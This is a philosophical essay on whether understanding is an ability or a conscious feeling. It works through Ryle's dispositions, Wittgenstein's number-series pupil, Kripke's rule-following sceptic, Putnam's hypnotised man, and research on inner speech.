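# Is understanding a capacity or a feeling? Performance, inner experience and introspective reports

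## What a capacity is and what a feeling of understanding is

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what it is to understand something, and an everyday case illustrates the disagreement. A student goes to a lecture on inflation. The explanations seem clear to her, at one point she suddenly feels that she gets it, and she leaves sure that she understood the lecture. Afterwards a friend asks her why printing money would make bread more expensive, and she can't answer. Did she understand the lecture?

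One answer is that she did understand the lecture, but had stopped understanding it by the time she reached the stairs. On this view, understanding is something conscious, such as clarity or a meaning present to the mind. The other answer is that she only felt as if she understood. On this second view, understanding the lecture means being able to explain it, apply it to a new case or spot the mistake in someone else's version, for example. If she could do nothing of that kind, she didn't understand it, however clear it felt.

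Nobody in this dispute denies that people have such feelings. The participants disagree about whether the feeling is the understanding, part of it, or only something that tends to accompany it. The answer affects, among other things, how far to trust people who say they have understood and what to look for in a machine.

### Occurrences, capacities and performances

An occurrence is something that happens at a time. A pain may start at noon and let up after an hour, and a tune has a beginning and an end even if it only runs in someone's head. A capacity is what someone or something is able to do, whether or not they are doing it now. A woman who knows the alphabet knows it while she is asleep or thinking about something else, and nothing in particular has to be going on in her for this to be true. A performance is a particular act that shows the capacity, such as reciting the letters or finding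 a name in an index. Performances and feelings are both occurrences, so knowing the alphabet is not identical with either.

A feeling of understanding is a conscious experience that seems to the person who has it to be, or to signal, understanding. It can be a sudden click or a sense of ease that lasts the whole hour. People who think understanding is conscious often mean the awareness of what the speaker is telling them, which is richer than a feeling of confidence. That awareness is still something a person has at a particular time, like the pain and the tune.

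A single successful performance is not enough to show that someone has a capacity, because it may have been luck. In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) describes a soldier who hits the bull's eye. To find out whether he was lucky or skilled, we would look at his other shots, whether he adjusts for the wind, and the advice he gives the man next to him. Ryle also describes a drunk chess player who makes the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan. The spectators put it down to luck, because most of his other moves break the rules and he couldn't describe the threat he has just escaped.

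A single failure proves just as little. Later in *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle considers a man who knows French but gives no sensible reply when someone speaks it to him in his sleep. Nobody concludes that he doesn't know the language. He might also fail when he is drunk or panicking, or when he reads a highly technical treatise. People expect him to cope with most ordinary tasks in French. By the same standard, the student's silence on the stairs is some evidence that she doesn't understand, but it isn't proof, since she may have been tired or flustered by the question.

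The matter can still be settled. Ryle says that one correct sum is too few to show that a boy can do long division, and that asking for a million would be silly. Twenty would be enough if they are well varied and new to him, and a teacher who watches how he works will be satisfied sooner.

The word "can" is ambiguous. In one of Ryle's examples, John Doe can swim because he has learned and not forgotten, while Richard Roe "can swim" only in the sense that he could learn. A bright student who would master the lecture after an evening with the textbook is like Richard Roe. She has a capacity to come to understand inflation, but someone who holds that understanding is a capacity would not say that she understands it yet.

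### Ryle on knowing how

Ryle starts from the difference between knowing that something is so (that the Romans had a camp in a certain place) and knowing how to do something (tie a reef-knot, argue, make a joke). His opponents, who accept what he calls the intellectualist legend, take knowing that to be basic. They hold that an act is intelligent because the person first considers the right rule or maxim in his mind and then carries it out. On this view, a chef recites the recipe to himself before he cooks.

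His main objection is a regress, and it goes like this.

1. Suppose every intelligent act needs a prior act of considering a suitable rule.
2. Considering rules is itself something people do well or badly. A man about to swim out to someone drowning has to call to mind a pertinent maxim and not a cooking recipe, and then has to see how the maxim applies to this sea and this swimmer.
3. So the considering, if he does it intelligently, needs a prior act of considering how to consider.
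4. That act needs another before it, and nobody could ever begin.

Some acts, then, must be intelligent because of how the person does them, not because of what went on beforehand. A boy knows how to play chess if he makes the permitted moves and protests at the forbidden ones, even if he could never state a rule. Being able to recite the rules is not enough if he can't make the moves.

This regress argument applies only to prior acts that a person can do cleverly or stupidly. A click of comprehension isn't such an act, so the argument doesn't count against the view that understanding is an experience, unless the experience is supposed to guide what the person does next, as a rule would.

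Ryle replaces the inner act with a disposition. To call glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if struck, even if nothing ever strikes it. Brittleness is a simple, "single-track" disposition because it shows itself in nearly the same way each time. Most of the dispositions that matter in people show themselves in many different ways. To convey her heroine's particular kind of pride, Jane Austen had to show her acting, talking and feeling in a great many situations, because naming one tendency would not have been enough. Similarly, a skater may keep telling everyone that the ice will hold, but if he stays near the edge of the pond and calls his children back from the middle, he has doubts.

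Ryle puts understanding under this heading: "Understanding is a part of knowing how." A person who knows how to tie a clove-hitch uses that knowledge in tying one, and also in teaching a pupil, imagining the knot correctly, predicting what a slip will lead to and tracing a botched knot back to the error. Someone following another person's tying uses the same knowledge without handling the rope. The follower needs some competence but not as much as the person tying, since otherwise pupils could not follow their teachers. This also explains why understanding comes in degrees. An ordinary chess player can partly follow a champion's strategy, whereas nobody partly knows that Sussex is an English county. The student on the stairs may also understand in part.

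Ryle distinguishes habits from intelligent capacities. He treats reciting the alphabet as a habit instilled by drill, in which each performance copies the last. Intelligent capacities come from training, and a person who has one watches for mistakes, adapts to new conditions and keeps learning, as a mountaineer does on icy rock in the dark. Knowing the alphabet is a capacity, but understanding in Ryle's sense requires more than a fixed routine.

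Ryle argues that sentences about dispositions don't report hidden events. They work like tickets for making inferences, so anyone who knows that John Doe knows French may conclude that he will make sense of the telegram. This is Ryle's reply to an old objection that mere potentialities are nothing actual, and that something must therefore be going on inside the sleeper to make it true that he knows French. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Daniel Dennett illustrates the point with a bank balance. Having one means that the bank is disposed to honour payments up to a certain sum, to release cash on demand, and so on indefinitely. Some machinery has to keep track of the balance, but a bank statement doesn't describe that machinery.

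According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle was describing how people support and dispute claims about each other's minds. Many readers have instead taken him for a behaviourist who wants to translate every statement about the mind into a list of statements about what a person would do. Such a list would never end, and the translation would be circular because it would have to keep mentioning the person's other beliefs and wants. The entry says Ryle never offered one. He accepted that people talk to themselves silently and do sums in their heads, and he regarded these as performances like any others, which happen to be private. Later philosophers, including David Armstrong and Jerry Fodor, kept the connection between mind and behaviour but thought of mental states as inner causes of what people do. Someone can hold that understanding is a capacity without deciding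 whether they were right, and modern defenders of the view disagree about how much the inner workings matter.

### Three claims about the feeling

"Understanding is something you feel" can mean any of these:

1. A feeling is what understanding is.
2. A feeling is needed for understanding.
3. A feeling is evidence of understanding.

Anyone who accepts that understanding is the feeling has to accept the other two claims as well, but the reverse doesn't hold. Most fires need oxygen even though oxygen isn't fire, and smoke is evidence of fire even though some fires burn without it. So a person might decide that the click the student felt on the stairs was not itself understanding, and still believe that nobody understands a lecture without being conscious of what it means. Or they might reject that too and believe only that a click is a fairly good sign of understanding, even though the student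 was wrong this time.

The claims also differ in what would refute them. A case of the feeling without understanding would refute the claim that understanding is the feeling, but not the claim that understanding requires a feeling. Refuting that second claim requires a case of understanding without any feeling. No single case can refute the claim that feelings are evidence of understanding. That would take a count, over many cases, of how often the feeling and understanding occur together.

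Ryle thinks that a person who had a "click of comprehension" but then found that he couldn't paraphrase, illustrate or recast the argument would take back his claim to have understood it. He also thinks people would credit someone with understanding who answered every examination question correctly but reported no click. If Ryle is right about what people would say, a click is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding. But a person who reports no click may still be quietly conscious throughout of what the argument means, so Ryle's remarks don't rule out the broader claim that understanding needs some experience. Wittgenstein raises the same issue with his case of a pupil who exclaims that he can continue a series of numbers.

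Philosophers of science reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Carl Hempel distrusted the notion of understanding because people in his day tied it to a subjective sense of familiarity, and an explanation, such as a conspiracy theory, can satisfy someone completely and still fail every objective test. Henk de Regt later separated the feeling of understanding from genuine understanding and argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) credits that distinction with helping to revive the subject. On de Regt's view, the feeling can still be useful evidence of understanding, just as a cough can be evidence of a cold without being necessary or sufficient for one.

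### Words, sentences, rules and reasons why

Hempel and de Regt were writing about scientific explanation, and what they say need not apply to understanding a word. There are at least four things to distinguish here.

To understand a word such as "inflation" is to grasp what it means wherever it appears. If understanding is a capacity, a person shows it by using the word properly, explaining it and noticing when someone misuses it. To understand a sentence is to grasp what it says, which takes more than knowing its words. Many people know every word in a clause of a tax form but can't tell what the clause requires of them. A rule covers cases nobody has met yet, and someone who understands it can apply it correctly to them, as a chess player does in positions he has never seen. People also understand why things happen, as when a man connects his spilled coffee with his knee knocking the table.

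The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* draws another distinction, between understanding why something is so and understanding a whole subject matter, such as politics. How the various forms of understanding are related is an open question. Bengson's *The Unity of Understanding* addresses it, with mechanics, musicians and comedians among its examples.

Some of the disagreement over the student may come from confusing these. She did not understand why more money raises the price of bread, but perhaps she understood every sentence the lecturer spoke and could have translated them all into Spanish. Her feeling of clarity would then have been accurate about the sentences, and her mistake would have been to take it as a sign that she understood the economics.

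### When to trust a report about one's own understanding

When the student says "I understood it" as she leaves, she is making an introspective report, a statement about her own mind that she hasn't checked against her performance. This report is easy to confuse with "It felt clear to me", but she could be right that it felt clear and wrong that she understood. The two reports are bound to be true or false together only if understanding is the feeling itself.

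People do sometimes withdraw such reports about themselves. Ryle gives an example about attention, in which a child trying to learn a poem believes he was concentrating hard because he kept his eyes on the page and stopped up his ears. Nothing distracted him, yet he can't recite the poem, say what it was about or find the errors in a classmate's version. His teacher rejects the claim, and the child may withdraw it himself. Ryle thinks that people judge their own understanding by the same sorts of test they use on others, though they are probably more easily satisfied in their own case. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, likewise argues that understanding is not transparent, meaning that people can't always tell whether they have it.

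Reports of understanding can still be reliable if they are calibrated, meaning that what people report matches how they later do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people leave a lecture, 60 saying they understood it and 40 saying they didn't, and all of them then take a good test. If 45 of the 60 pass and only 10 of the 40, the reports are informative, because the pass rate is 75 per cent in the first group and 25 per cent in the second. If 36 of the 60 pass and 24 of the 40, the rate is 60 per cent in both groups, and the reports don't help predict who will pass. Telling these cases apart requires results from both groups, because most of the people who said they understood pass in either case.

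A test like this measures understanding by performance, which doesn't have to beg the question against someone who thinks understanding is conscious. They can agree that people who understand usually do better, and treat the test as evidence of understanding without defining understanding as performance. A stronger objection is that the test may come too late. A student who understood something at noon but had lost that understanding by one o'clock would fail a test given at one. Testers can address this by asking the questions immediately and varying them enough that neither a lucky answer nor a momentary lapse decides the result.

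## The pupil who says "Now I can go on"

Ryle's candidate who answers every question without feeling a click of comprehension may still have been aware of the meaning all along. People who think understanding is conscious have a better example in understanding that comes so suddenly that the person cries out. Wittgenstein examines such a case in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a posthumous book of numbered remarks, many of them exchanges with an imagined opponent.

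Just before describing the case, Wittgenstein notes that "knows" is closely related to "can" and "is able to", and also to "understands". This fits the view that understanding is a capacity. But people also say "Now I know!" and "Now I understand!", as if something had just happened to them, which raises the question of what happened.

### What may have happened in B

One person, A, writes down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29. Another, B, watches and looks for the law of the series, until he exclaims that he can go on. The next number is 41. Wittgenstein describes several things that may have happened in B:

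- B was trying out formulas. After A wrote 19 he tried n² + n − 1, where n is a number's place in the series, and 29 confirmed it.
- No formula occurred to him. He watched with a feeling of tension and some vague thoughts, asked himself what the differences were, and found 4, 6, 8, 10.
- He recognised the series, as most people would recognise 1, 3, 5, 7, 9.
- He said nothing and simply carried on, perhaps with a sensation of "that's easy!", like the quick intake of breath of someone slightly startled.
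- Nothing at all occurred to him except that he suddenly said the words, perhaps with relief, and he then continued the series correctly without the formula.

None of these is the understanding. B doesn't need any particular one of them, because he could have understood in one of the other ways. And the ones that happen in his mind are not enough. The formula might come to him as a string of symbols he once saw on a blackboard, with no idea what to do with the n. He might notice the differences and see no pattern in them. The sensation of ease might come just before he writes 40. (Wittgenstein argues in the same way about reading, with a man whom a drug makes feel that he is reciting by heart.)

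The formula must occur to B together with a grasp of what it means, but that grasp is what needed explaining.

The last item on the list counts against the view that sudden understanding needs a special experience. It doesn't show that B could have understood without being conscious at all, because he was awake and looking at the numbers, and someone could say that he was conscious of the series the whole time.

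### Duration, error, accompaniment and application

Wittgenstein said that philosophy draws no conclusions. In the revised edition of *Wittgenstein*, Kenny (2006) believes Wittgenstein meant this seriously, but notes that the *Investigations* contains many passages that anyone else would call arguments. On Kenny's reading, Wittgenstein treats a confused idea as if it were a real claim and draws consequences from it until the person who holds it no longer wants to. Any version with premises and a conclusion is therefore tidier than what Wittgenstein wrote. Four such arguments bear on B.

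The argument from duration is about words a person already understands.

1. Pain, excitement and depression are states of consciousness that go on for a time. A man can be in continuous pain since yesterday, and a doctor can ask him when it eased.
2. A man can also have understood a word since yesterday, but it would be odd to add "continuously", and odder to ask him when he stopped understanding it.
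3. So understanding a word is not a state of consciousness in the way that pain is.

Wittgenstein makes the same point about chess. If people knew how to play only while making a move, it would be strange that knowing how to play takes so much less time than playing a game.

He allows that understanding can sometimes stop abruptly. A stroke might make someone lose a word at three in the afternoon. But her family would work out the time by asking when she could last use the word, whereas a headache ends when it stops hurting. The argument is weaker against B, whose understanding did begin at a particular moment. Still, capacities can begin suddenly too, as when a burglar hears the combination to a safe and can then open it, so a sudden beginning doesn't make something an experience.

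The argument from error starts with a question: must I know whether I understand a word?

1. If understanding were a feeling, anyone who sincerely took himself to have it would have it.
2. People sometimes think they understand a word and then find that they didn't. Wittgenstein's example is a person who thought he knew what "relative" and "absolute" motion meant.
3. So understanding is not a feeling.

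The first premise is plausible for feelings like pain. Wright (2000), in *Self-Knowledge*, says that a statement such as "I have a headache" is true if the speaker is sincere and understands the words. But a defender of conscious understanding could compare it with seeing instead. Macbeth seems to see a dagger and doesn't, and nobody concludes that seeing isn't an experience. This is a fair reply, but the defender must then concede that if real and apparent understanding can seem just the same to the person at the time, real understanding depends on something more than how it seems.

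The defender could also say, as some would about the student on the stairs, that the person did understand and then lost it. Wittgenstein thinks this is sometimes right. If B exclaims but an unforeseen interruption stops him from writing, he can still insist afterwards that he knew how to go on. But merely getting stuck doesn't count as an interruption. Wittgenstein also imagines a man who keeps crying "Now I have it!" but can never show that he does. It may seem to the man that he immediately forgot each time. This is believable once, but after fifty such episodes the only evidence that he understood each time is that he says so.

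The argument from common accompaniment gives the opponent more. Suppose that psychologists found something that happens every time anyone understands anything.

1. Something can go with understanding in every case and still be different from it, as a heartbeat is.
2. So finding it in every case would not show that it was the understanding.

This conclusion is modest, because the thing discovered could still be necessary for understanding, or even be the understanding itself. Chemists found out that water is H₂O, although people had always recognised water by other means. But the psychologists would first have had to decide which of their subjects understood by seeing what they could do. The comparison with water also suits a hidden process in the brain better than a conscious experience, since B is supposed to be acquainted with the experience already. Wittgenstein finds even the idea of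 a hidden process puzzling, because he does not see how B's understanding could have been hidden from B when he said "Now I understand" because he understood.

The argument from application is the most fundamental, because it covers anything that might come before the mind. Suppose a drawing of a cube comes to mind when someone hears the word "cube". If he then calls a triangular prism a cube, he seems to have gone against the picture, but the drawing does fit the prism under some methods of projecting one shape onto another. Imagining the method of projection as well, perhaps as two cubes joined by lines, doesn't help, because he could apply that diagram in different ways too.

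1. People can apply any picture, formula or instruction in more than one way.
2. If two people have the same thing before their minds but apply it differently, they don't mean the same by the word.
3. So what comes before the mind does not by itself settle what a person understands.
4. Adding an instruction for applying it only adds one more thing that people can apply in more than one way.

In B's series, the formula n² + n − 1 + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) gives the same first five numbers as n² + n − 1, because one of the brackets is zero at each of those places. At the sixth place the brackets multiply to 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, so the two formulas differ by 120.

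| Place in the series (n) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First formula | 1 | 5 | 11 | 19 | 29 | 41 | 55 |
| Second formula | 1 | 5 | 11 | 19 | 29 | 161 | 775 |

So the five numbers A wrote don't determine the sixth. B's formula doesn't determine it either, even though the two formulas are different on paper. Suppose B has "n² + n − 1" clearly in mind but writes 161. When A protests, B replies that this is how one uses such a formula from the sixth place on. Wittgenstein describes a similar pupil, who is told to add 2 each time. He does well up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. He naturally takes the order as other people would take an order to start with steps of 2 and make the steps bigger by 2 after every thousand.

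People ordinarily know what to do with a drawing of a cube, because nearly everyone applies such drawings in the same way, so Wittgenstein doesn't conclude that any application is as good as any other. He treats the application as a criterion of understanding. Something is a criterion if the word's meaning makes it grounds for applying the word. If B writes 41, 55, 71, that is a criterion of his having understood, whereas a smile is at most a sign that people have learned from experience to connect with understanding.

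### Kripke's sceptic

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher and logician Saul Kripke developed the argument from application into a doubt about meaning in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls the book the most widely discussed commentary on Wittgenstein's remarks about rules.

Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, she should say 5. He suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every sum she has done fits quus as well as it fits addition. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, some fact about her should make it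 false. The sceptic lets her remember everything she has ever done, thought and felt, and asks her to name that fact.

She might say that meaning plus has a special feel, which she knows by introspection as she knows a headache. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, thinks Kripke's answer is decisive, although he disagrees with Kripke about much else. Kripke asks how a feel could have anything to do with whether the answer to 68 + 57 is 125. Even if some feel did always go with meaning plus, remembering it would help her only if she also remembered that it went with plus, which assumes an answer to the sceptic's question about what she meant.

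So far this is bad news only for the view that understanding is an experience. But Kripke also rejects the suggestion that she meant plus because she was disposed to give the sum. Boghossian, in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), regards this as the more important and more controversial part of the case. Kripke raises three problems:

1. Her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she had taken them in, so she has no disposition to give their sum. Her dispositions don't distinguish plus from a function that departs from it only for such numbers.
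2. People can have dispositions to make mistakes. The Stanford entry describes Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith meant whatever he was disposed to answer, 28 would be correct, and he would merely be using "plus" for another function.
3. If she means plus, she *should* say 125. A disposition tells us only what she will say.

These problems refute a simple capacity view, on which understanding "plus" just means being disposed to give certain answers. Someone who held that view could never call Smith's answer a mistake.

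Some philosophers have tried to defend the dispositional account. Simon Blackburn points out that a glass is fragile even in places it will never reach, such as Alpha Centauri, and suggests that the woman's dispositions similarly extend to enormous numbers. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could break there while remaining the same glass, whereas she would need something like a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen, but nobody thinks this gives her the potential to be world chess champion.

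A better reply is that a capacity isn't that sort of disposition. Wright says that understanding an expression is "more like an ability than a disposition", roughly a fallible ability to fit one's use of it to certain constraints. People can have an ability and still fail when they exercise it. A competent typist makes mistakes, and they are mistakes because of what she is trying and able to do. Smith may likewise be able to add and still go wrong, especially if he sees his mistake when someone shows him the carried ten. In *Wittgenstein on Meaning* (1984), McGinn also answers Kripke by saying that understanding consists in an ability to use signs.

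The sceptic will ask what makes it the ability to add rather than the ability to quadd. It is hard to see how to answer without mentioning addition, so the reply doesn't explain meaning in terms of something more basic. Many philosophers accept that nothing could explain it that way. John McDowell thinks the puzzle depends on the false assumption that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting before it can settle what is correct. Hannah Ginsborg takes a position in between, on which a person who means plus is disposed to answer in a certain way and also takes those answers to be appropriate, without first consulting a rule. The Stanford entry objects that this pattern, too, seems to fit more than one interpretation.

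The claim that to understand "plus" is to be able to add survives Kripke's argument, as long as it isn't offered as an account of meaning built up from bare responses. That is enough for a teacher who wants to know whether a child understands addition. The sceptic's alternatives don't matter to her in practice, because she will never meet a child who suddenly answers 5. Kripke's argument also gives no reason to go back to explaining understanding by experiences, since that explanation failed before the one based on dispositions did.

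### Knowing at once that one understands

Wittgenstein's opponent has a harder objection. He says that when I claim to understand the rule of a series, I'm surely not doing so because I have found out how I've applied it so far, and that in my own case I simply know. He seems right, since people say "I understand" straight away, without observing themselves, and are usually correct.

This is odd if understanding is a capacity. To find out whether a rope will hold a climber, someone has to test it or know something about ropes of that kind. In his 2000 essay, Wright remarks that people need evidence even to judge their own patience or honesty. If a woman knows better than others how patient she is, that may be just because she has seen more of the evidence. But B says he can go on without consulting any evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a later statement of the puzzle,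 in which Wright says that people speak effortlessly and reliably about their own states even when those states have no distinctive feel and must fit what they do in situations they haven't yet considered.

Someone who thinks understanding is an experience can say that B knows he understands because he looks inward and sees it. But if B could see it directly, it would be hard to explain how the man on whom light is always dawning goes wrong. Wright rejects the explanation because only B could make these inner observations, which would make everyone else's knowledge of his mind inferior and open to the old doubt about whether other people have minds at all.

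Wittgenstein answers that it is misleading to call "Now I know how to go on!" a description of a mental state. We might instead call it a "signal", and people judge whether B used it rightly by what B does next. Wittgenstein compares it to an instinctive sound, a glad start. Similarly, a fielder who shouts "Mine!" as the ball comes down is signalling to the others, not reporting an ability he found by inspecting himself. They leave the ball to him and see whether he catches it.

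Remembering a forgotten tune works the same way. A man who has been trying to remember one suddenly says "Now I know it" and sings it. The whole tune can't have sounded in his head in that instant. Even if he felt as if it were all there, he may still get stuck in the third bar.

According to Wittgenstein, the circumstances entitle B to his signal, even though he hasn't observed anything. B has learned algebra and has used such formulas before. Someone who had never done any algebra would have no right to say that he could go on, even if the same symbols flashed before him with the same thrill. B doesn't have to think about his schooling, and his exclamation isn't shorthand for a description of it. Nor does he reason that experiences like this one have led to success in the past. A person who is certain that fire will burn him may owe that certainty to earlier burns without using them as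 premises. Wittgenstein asks what could justify B's certainty better than success, if B has no reasons to give.

The way people learn to say "Now I can go on" may explain why they are usually right, though Wittgenstein only hints at this when he tells his readers to think how they learned such expressions. A child who keeps shouting "I know!" and then has nothing to say will meet with laughter or impatience, and will probably become more careful. By the time he is an adult, the words come to him mostly when he can go on. Wittgenstein didn't count how often they come at the right time, which one would have to do to find out.

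Calling the exclamation a "signal" can't be the whole answer, because people also say that B was right or wrong, as Wittgenstein himself does when he discusses interruptions. So the exclamation must be capable of being true or false. It can still be a signal, since a lookout who cries "Ship!" gives a signal and also says something true or false.

Wright has a more basic complaint. He agrees with Wittgenstein that such statements rest on no evidence, that they carry authority, and that inner observation doesn't explain this authority. But he finds that Wittgenstein offers no other explanation, because Wittgenstein regarded the demand for one as a mistake. Wright is understandably uncomfortable with this. If a lamp lit up whenever a distant tank was full, we would want to know how the two were connected, and wouldn't be satisfied to hear that such lamps just do that.

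In the 1984 paper, Wright argued that ordinary intention behaves as understanding seems to. Suppose that I intend to prosecute anyone who trespasses on my land. I know that I intend this without inferring it from anything, and the intention covers every future trespasser, although I have thought of none of them. If people can know their intentions in this way, the woman can tell Kripke's sceptic that she simply remembers meaning plus. The sceptic assumed that she had to infer it from other facts. By that standard, nobody could know that he saw rain yesterday, since damp ground and newspaper reports never prove that he did. Wright admits that the ordinary notion of intention might be incoherent, but he thinks nothing in the sceptic's argument shows that it is.

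Intention explains only part of B's authority, however. If someone asks B which rule he has in mind, he can say "n² + n − 1", and nobody else is better placed to answer. His word about what he means is close to final. But he may mean exactly that formula and still be unable to square 17. His claim that he can continue the series is good evidence that he can, but his next few numbers may prove him wrong.

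### Dispositions and behaviourism

Wittgenstein was uncomfortable even with calling understanding a disposition, though his attention to what B does next can make him look like a behaviourist, as Ryle did to many readers. People who say that knowing the alphabet is a state of mind, he writes, are thinking of a state of some apparatus, perhaps the brain, that explains how a person manages to recite it. He calls such a state a disposition. But then there should be two ways to find out whether a child knows the alphabet, seeing what she does and examining how the apparatus is built, and nobody has ever examined the apparatus before deciding that a child knows her letters.

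Ryle used the word "disposition" differently. When he called someone's knowledge a disposition, he meant to avoid talking about hidden machinery, so Wittgenstein's objection doesn't apply to his view.

Wittgenstein's opponent asks whether he is a behaviourist in disguise who thinks that everything except behaviour is a fiction. Wittgenstein replies that if he speaks of a fiction, it is a grammatical one, meaning a false picture of how a word works. He does not deny that people remember things, and he accepts that hearing a tune in one's head and having a pain that comes and goes are mental processes. He also grants that B may well have had a special experience on seeing the principle. He only advises his reader to "try not to think of understanding as a 'mental process' at all" and to ask instead in what circumstances people say that they know how to go on.

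## The man who thinks in Japanese without understanding it

B catches on in an instant, so there isn't much in his mind to examine. In the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagines someone with a whole stream of thought.

Putnam imagines a hypnotist persuading a man who knows no Japanese that he understands it. Japanese sentences run through the man's mind, along with a feeling of understanding. Putnam suggests that the illusion might even fool a Japanese telepath. But the man can't use the words in the right situations or answer questions about what he has been "thinking", and if someone interrupted to ask what the words meant, he would find that he couldn't say. Putnam concludes that the man doesn't understand the sentences.

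Putnam then supposes that the sentences happen to describe trees, which the man has never seen or heard of. Images that look like trees accompany the words, but they come from splashes of paint that happened to have that shape. Everything the man could notice in his own mind may now match what goes on in a Japanese speaker who is thinking about trees. Putnam argues that none of it refers to trees, just as an ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand hasn't drawn Churchill. He admits that the coincidences are absurdly unlikely, but his argument only requires them to be possible.

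### The man with no inner monologue

Putnam also describes a man who speaks perfectly good English and gives his opinions at length when asked. No words or images go through his head unless he is speaking aloud. He types letters and goes to the shops, and if someone asks what he is doing, he gives a sensible answer. Nobody would hesitate to say that he was conscious, or that he disliked rock and roll if he was always complaining about it.

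Putnam concludes that no set of mental events is either sufficient or necessary for understanding. By mental events he means whatever a person can find in his own mind by introspection. The hypnotised man could have all of them and still not understand, and the man with no inner monologue understands without them.

The second conclusion goes further than the example supports. Putnam says that this man hears his own voice, has the usual impressions of his surroundings, and has a general "feeling of understanding". Someone who thinks that understanding is felt can therefore accept the whole example, because the man lacks inner speech and images but has the feeling that this view requires.

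Putnam could also have removed the feeling. The man would then talk just as sensibly, but if asked whether his words felt clear, he would say they didn't feel like anything in particular. It is hard to see why we should stop saying he understands English, and many people are probably in his position when they order a coffee. But like B, he would still be awake and conscious of something. Ryle's sleeping man who knows French is a better example, at least of knowing a language rather than following a sentence on one occasion.

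Some real people come close to Putnam's man. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) recruited 46 people who reported little inner speech and 47 who reported a lot, out of 1,037 who had answered a questionnaire. When shown five unrelated words, the first group recalled an average of 3.69 in the right position and the second group 4.19. The people with little inner speech also found it harder to judge whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed. They did no worse at switching between adding and subtracting, even when they had to remember for themselves which operation came next. Having little inner speech seems to be a disadvantage mainly when people have to remember how words sound. These results give no reason to think that they don't understand English.

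Nedergaard and Lupyan also concluded that some people have no inner speech at all. In a commentary, *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, Lind replied that they had no compelling evidence for this. A later commentary, *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, suggests that people with almost no inner speech probably exist, but that it may be impossible in practice to distinguish them from people with none. Putnam's argument doesn't depend on anyone lacking inner speech entirely. *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia* reports that people interrupted at random moments and asked what is in their minds report inner speech only about 20 per cent of the time on average. Most people therefore have no inner monologue for much of the day, though they may have images or feelings instead.

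### The blue flash

Putnam doubts, judging by his own introspection, that there is some other experience people have when they understand something and at no other time, but he argues that it wouldn't matter if there were. In one of his examples, a mathematician has a "blue flash" in his mind whenever he understands a proof, and never otherwise. The flash would be excellent evidence that he understood the proof, but it wouldn't be the understanding itself, because a hypnotist could give the same flash to someone who can't follow the proof.

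Putnam thinks every experience is in the same position as the flash, even one that seems more relevant than a patch of colour. The feeling of understanding may seem to be an exception only because people have named it after the understanding it usually accompanies.

Putnam's example adds to Wittgenstein's argument from common accompaniment, which left open the possibility that something that always accompanies understanding might be the understanding itself. Putnam tries to rule that out by describing someone who has the accompaniment but doesn't understand.

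### Reading under the influence of a drug

Putnam presents his argument as a very short version of Wittgenstein's, and the *Investigations* contains a similar pair of cases about reading. By "reading" Wittgenstein means only turning print into speech, whether or not the reader understands the text. One case makes it seem that a man simply knows whether he is reading. He has learned a Russian sentence by heart and recites it while looking at a page of Cyrillic, to make someone believe he can read it. He has none of the sensations of reading, and perhaps some sensations of cheating.

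Wittgenstein imagines two cases in which a drug makes the sensations of reading misleading. In the first, a fluent reader correctly reads aloud a text he has never seen before, but feels as if he were reciting something he had learned by heart. He is surely reading, since he had no chance to learn the text. In the second, a man looks at a row of marks that may not belong to any alphabet and speaks as if he were reading them, with all the sensations of reading. Wittgenstein thinks some people would call this reading and others wouldn't.

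He then supposes that the man reads five of the marks as ABOVE, reads the same five in reverse order as EVOBA, and keeps to the same letters in further tests. Now we would be inclined to say that the man has made up an alphabet on the spot and is reading it. We would change our minds because of how he treats the marks, even though his sensations needn't have changed. Similarly, if the hypnotised man began to answer Japanese questions sensibly and to use the Japanese word for "tree" when he saw one, we would start to wonder whether the hypnotist had somehow taught him Japanese.

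Wittgenstein doesn't think there is always a sharp line. A pupil copying print into handwriting from a table of letters might always write b for A and c for B, and he would still be using the table, though oddly. If he shifts by one more letter each time A comes up, he is still following a rule. As the rules get more complicated, it becomes hard to say how his copying differs from writing letters at random. Wittgenstein concludes that "reading" covers a family of cases, which people judge by different criteria in different circumstances. Putnam's two men are easier to judge because he puts them at opposite extremes.

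### What imagining the two apart can prove

Being able to imagine one thing without another doesn't prove that they are two things. People once imagined the morning star without the evening star, and both are the planet Venus. In an earlier essay, *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam has an imaginary philosopher argue that pain and a brain event would be two things even if they were perfectly correlated. The philosopher says that the brain event would have a certain voltage, and that it would be senseless to say that of a pain. This doesn't show that they are two things, because it would once have sounded senseless to say that the heat of a gas was the motion of its molecules.

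The hypnotised man is a better example than the stargazers, who went wrong because they didn't know what they were looking at. Someone who says that understanding is a feeling can't easily reply that we don't know which feeling we are imagining, since a feeling is just what it seems to be to the person who has it. It is also clear that the man doesn't understand Japanese. He can't say what a single word means, and hardly anyone would insist that he knows the language, whatever their theory of understanding.

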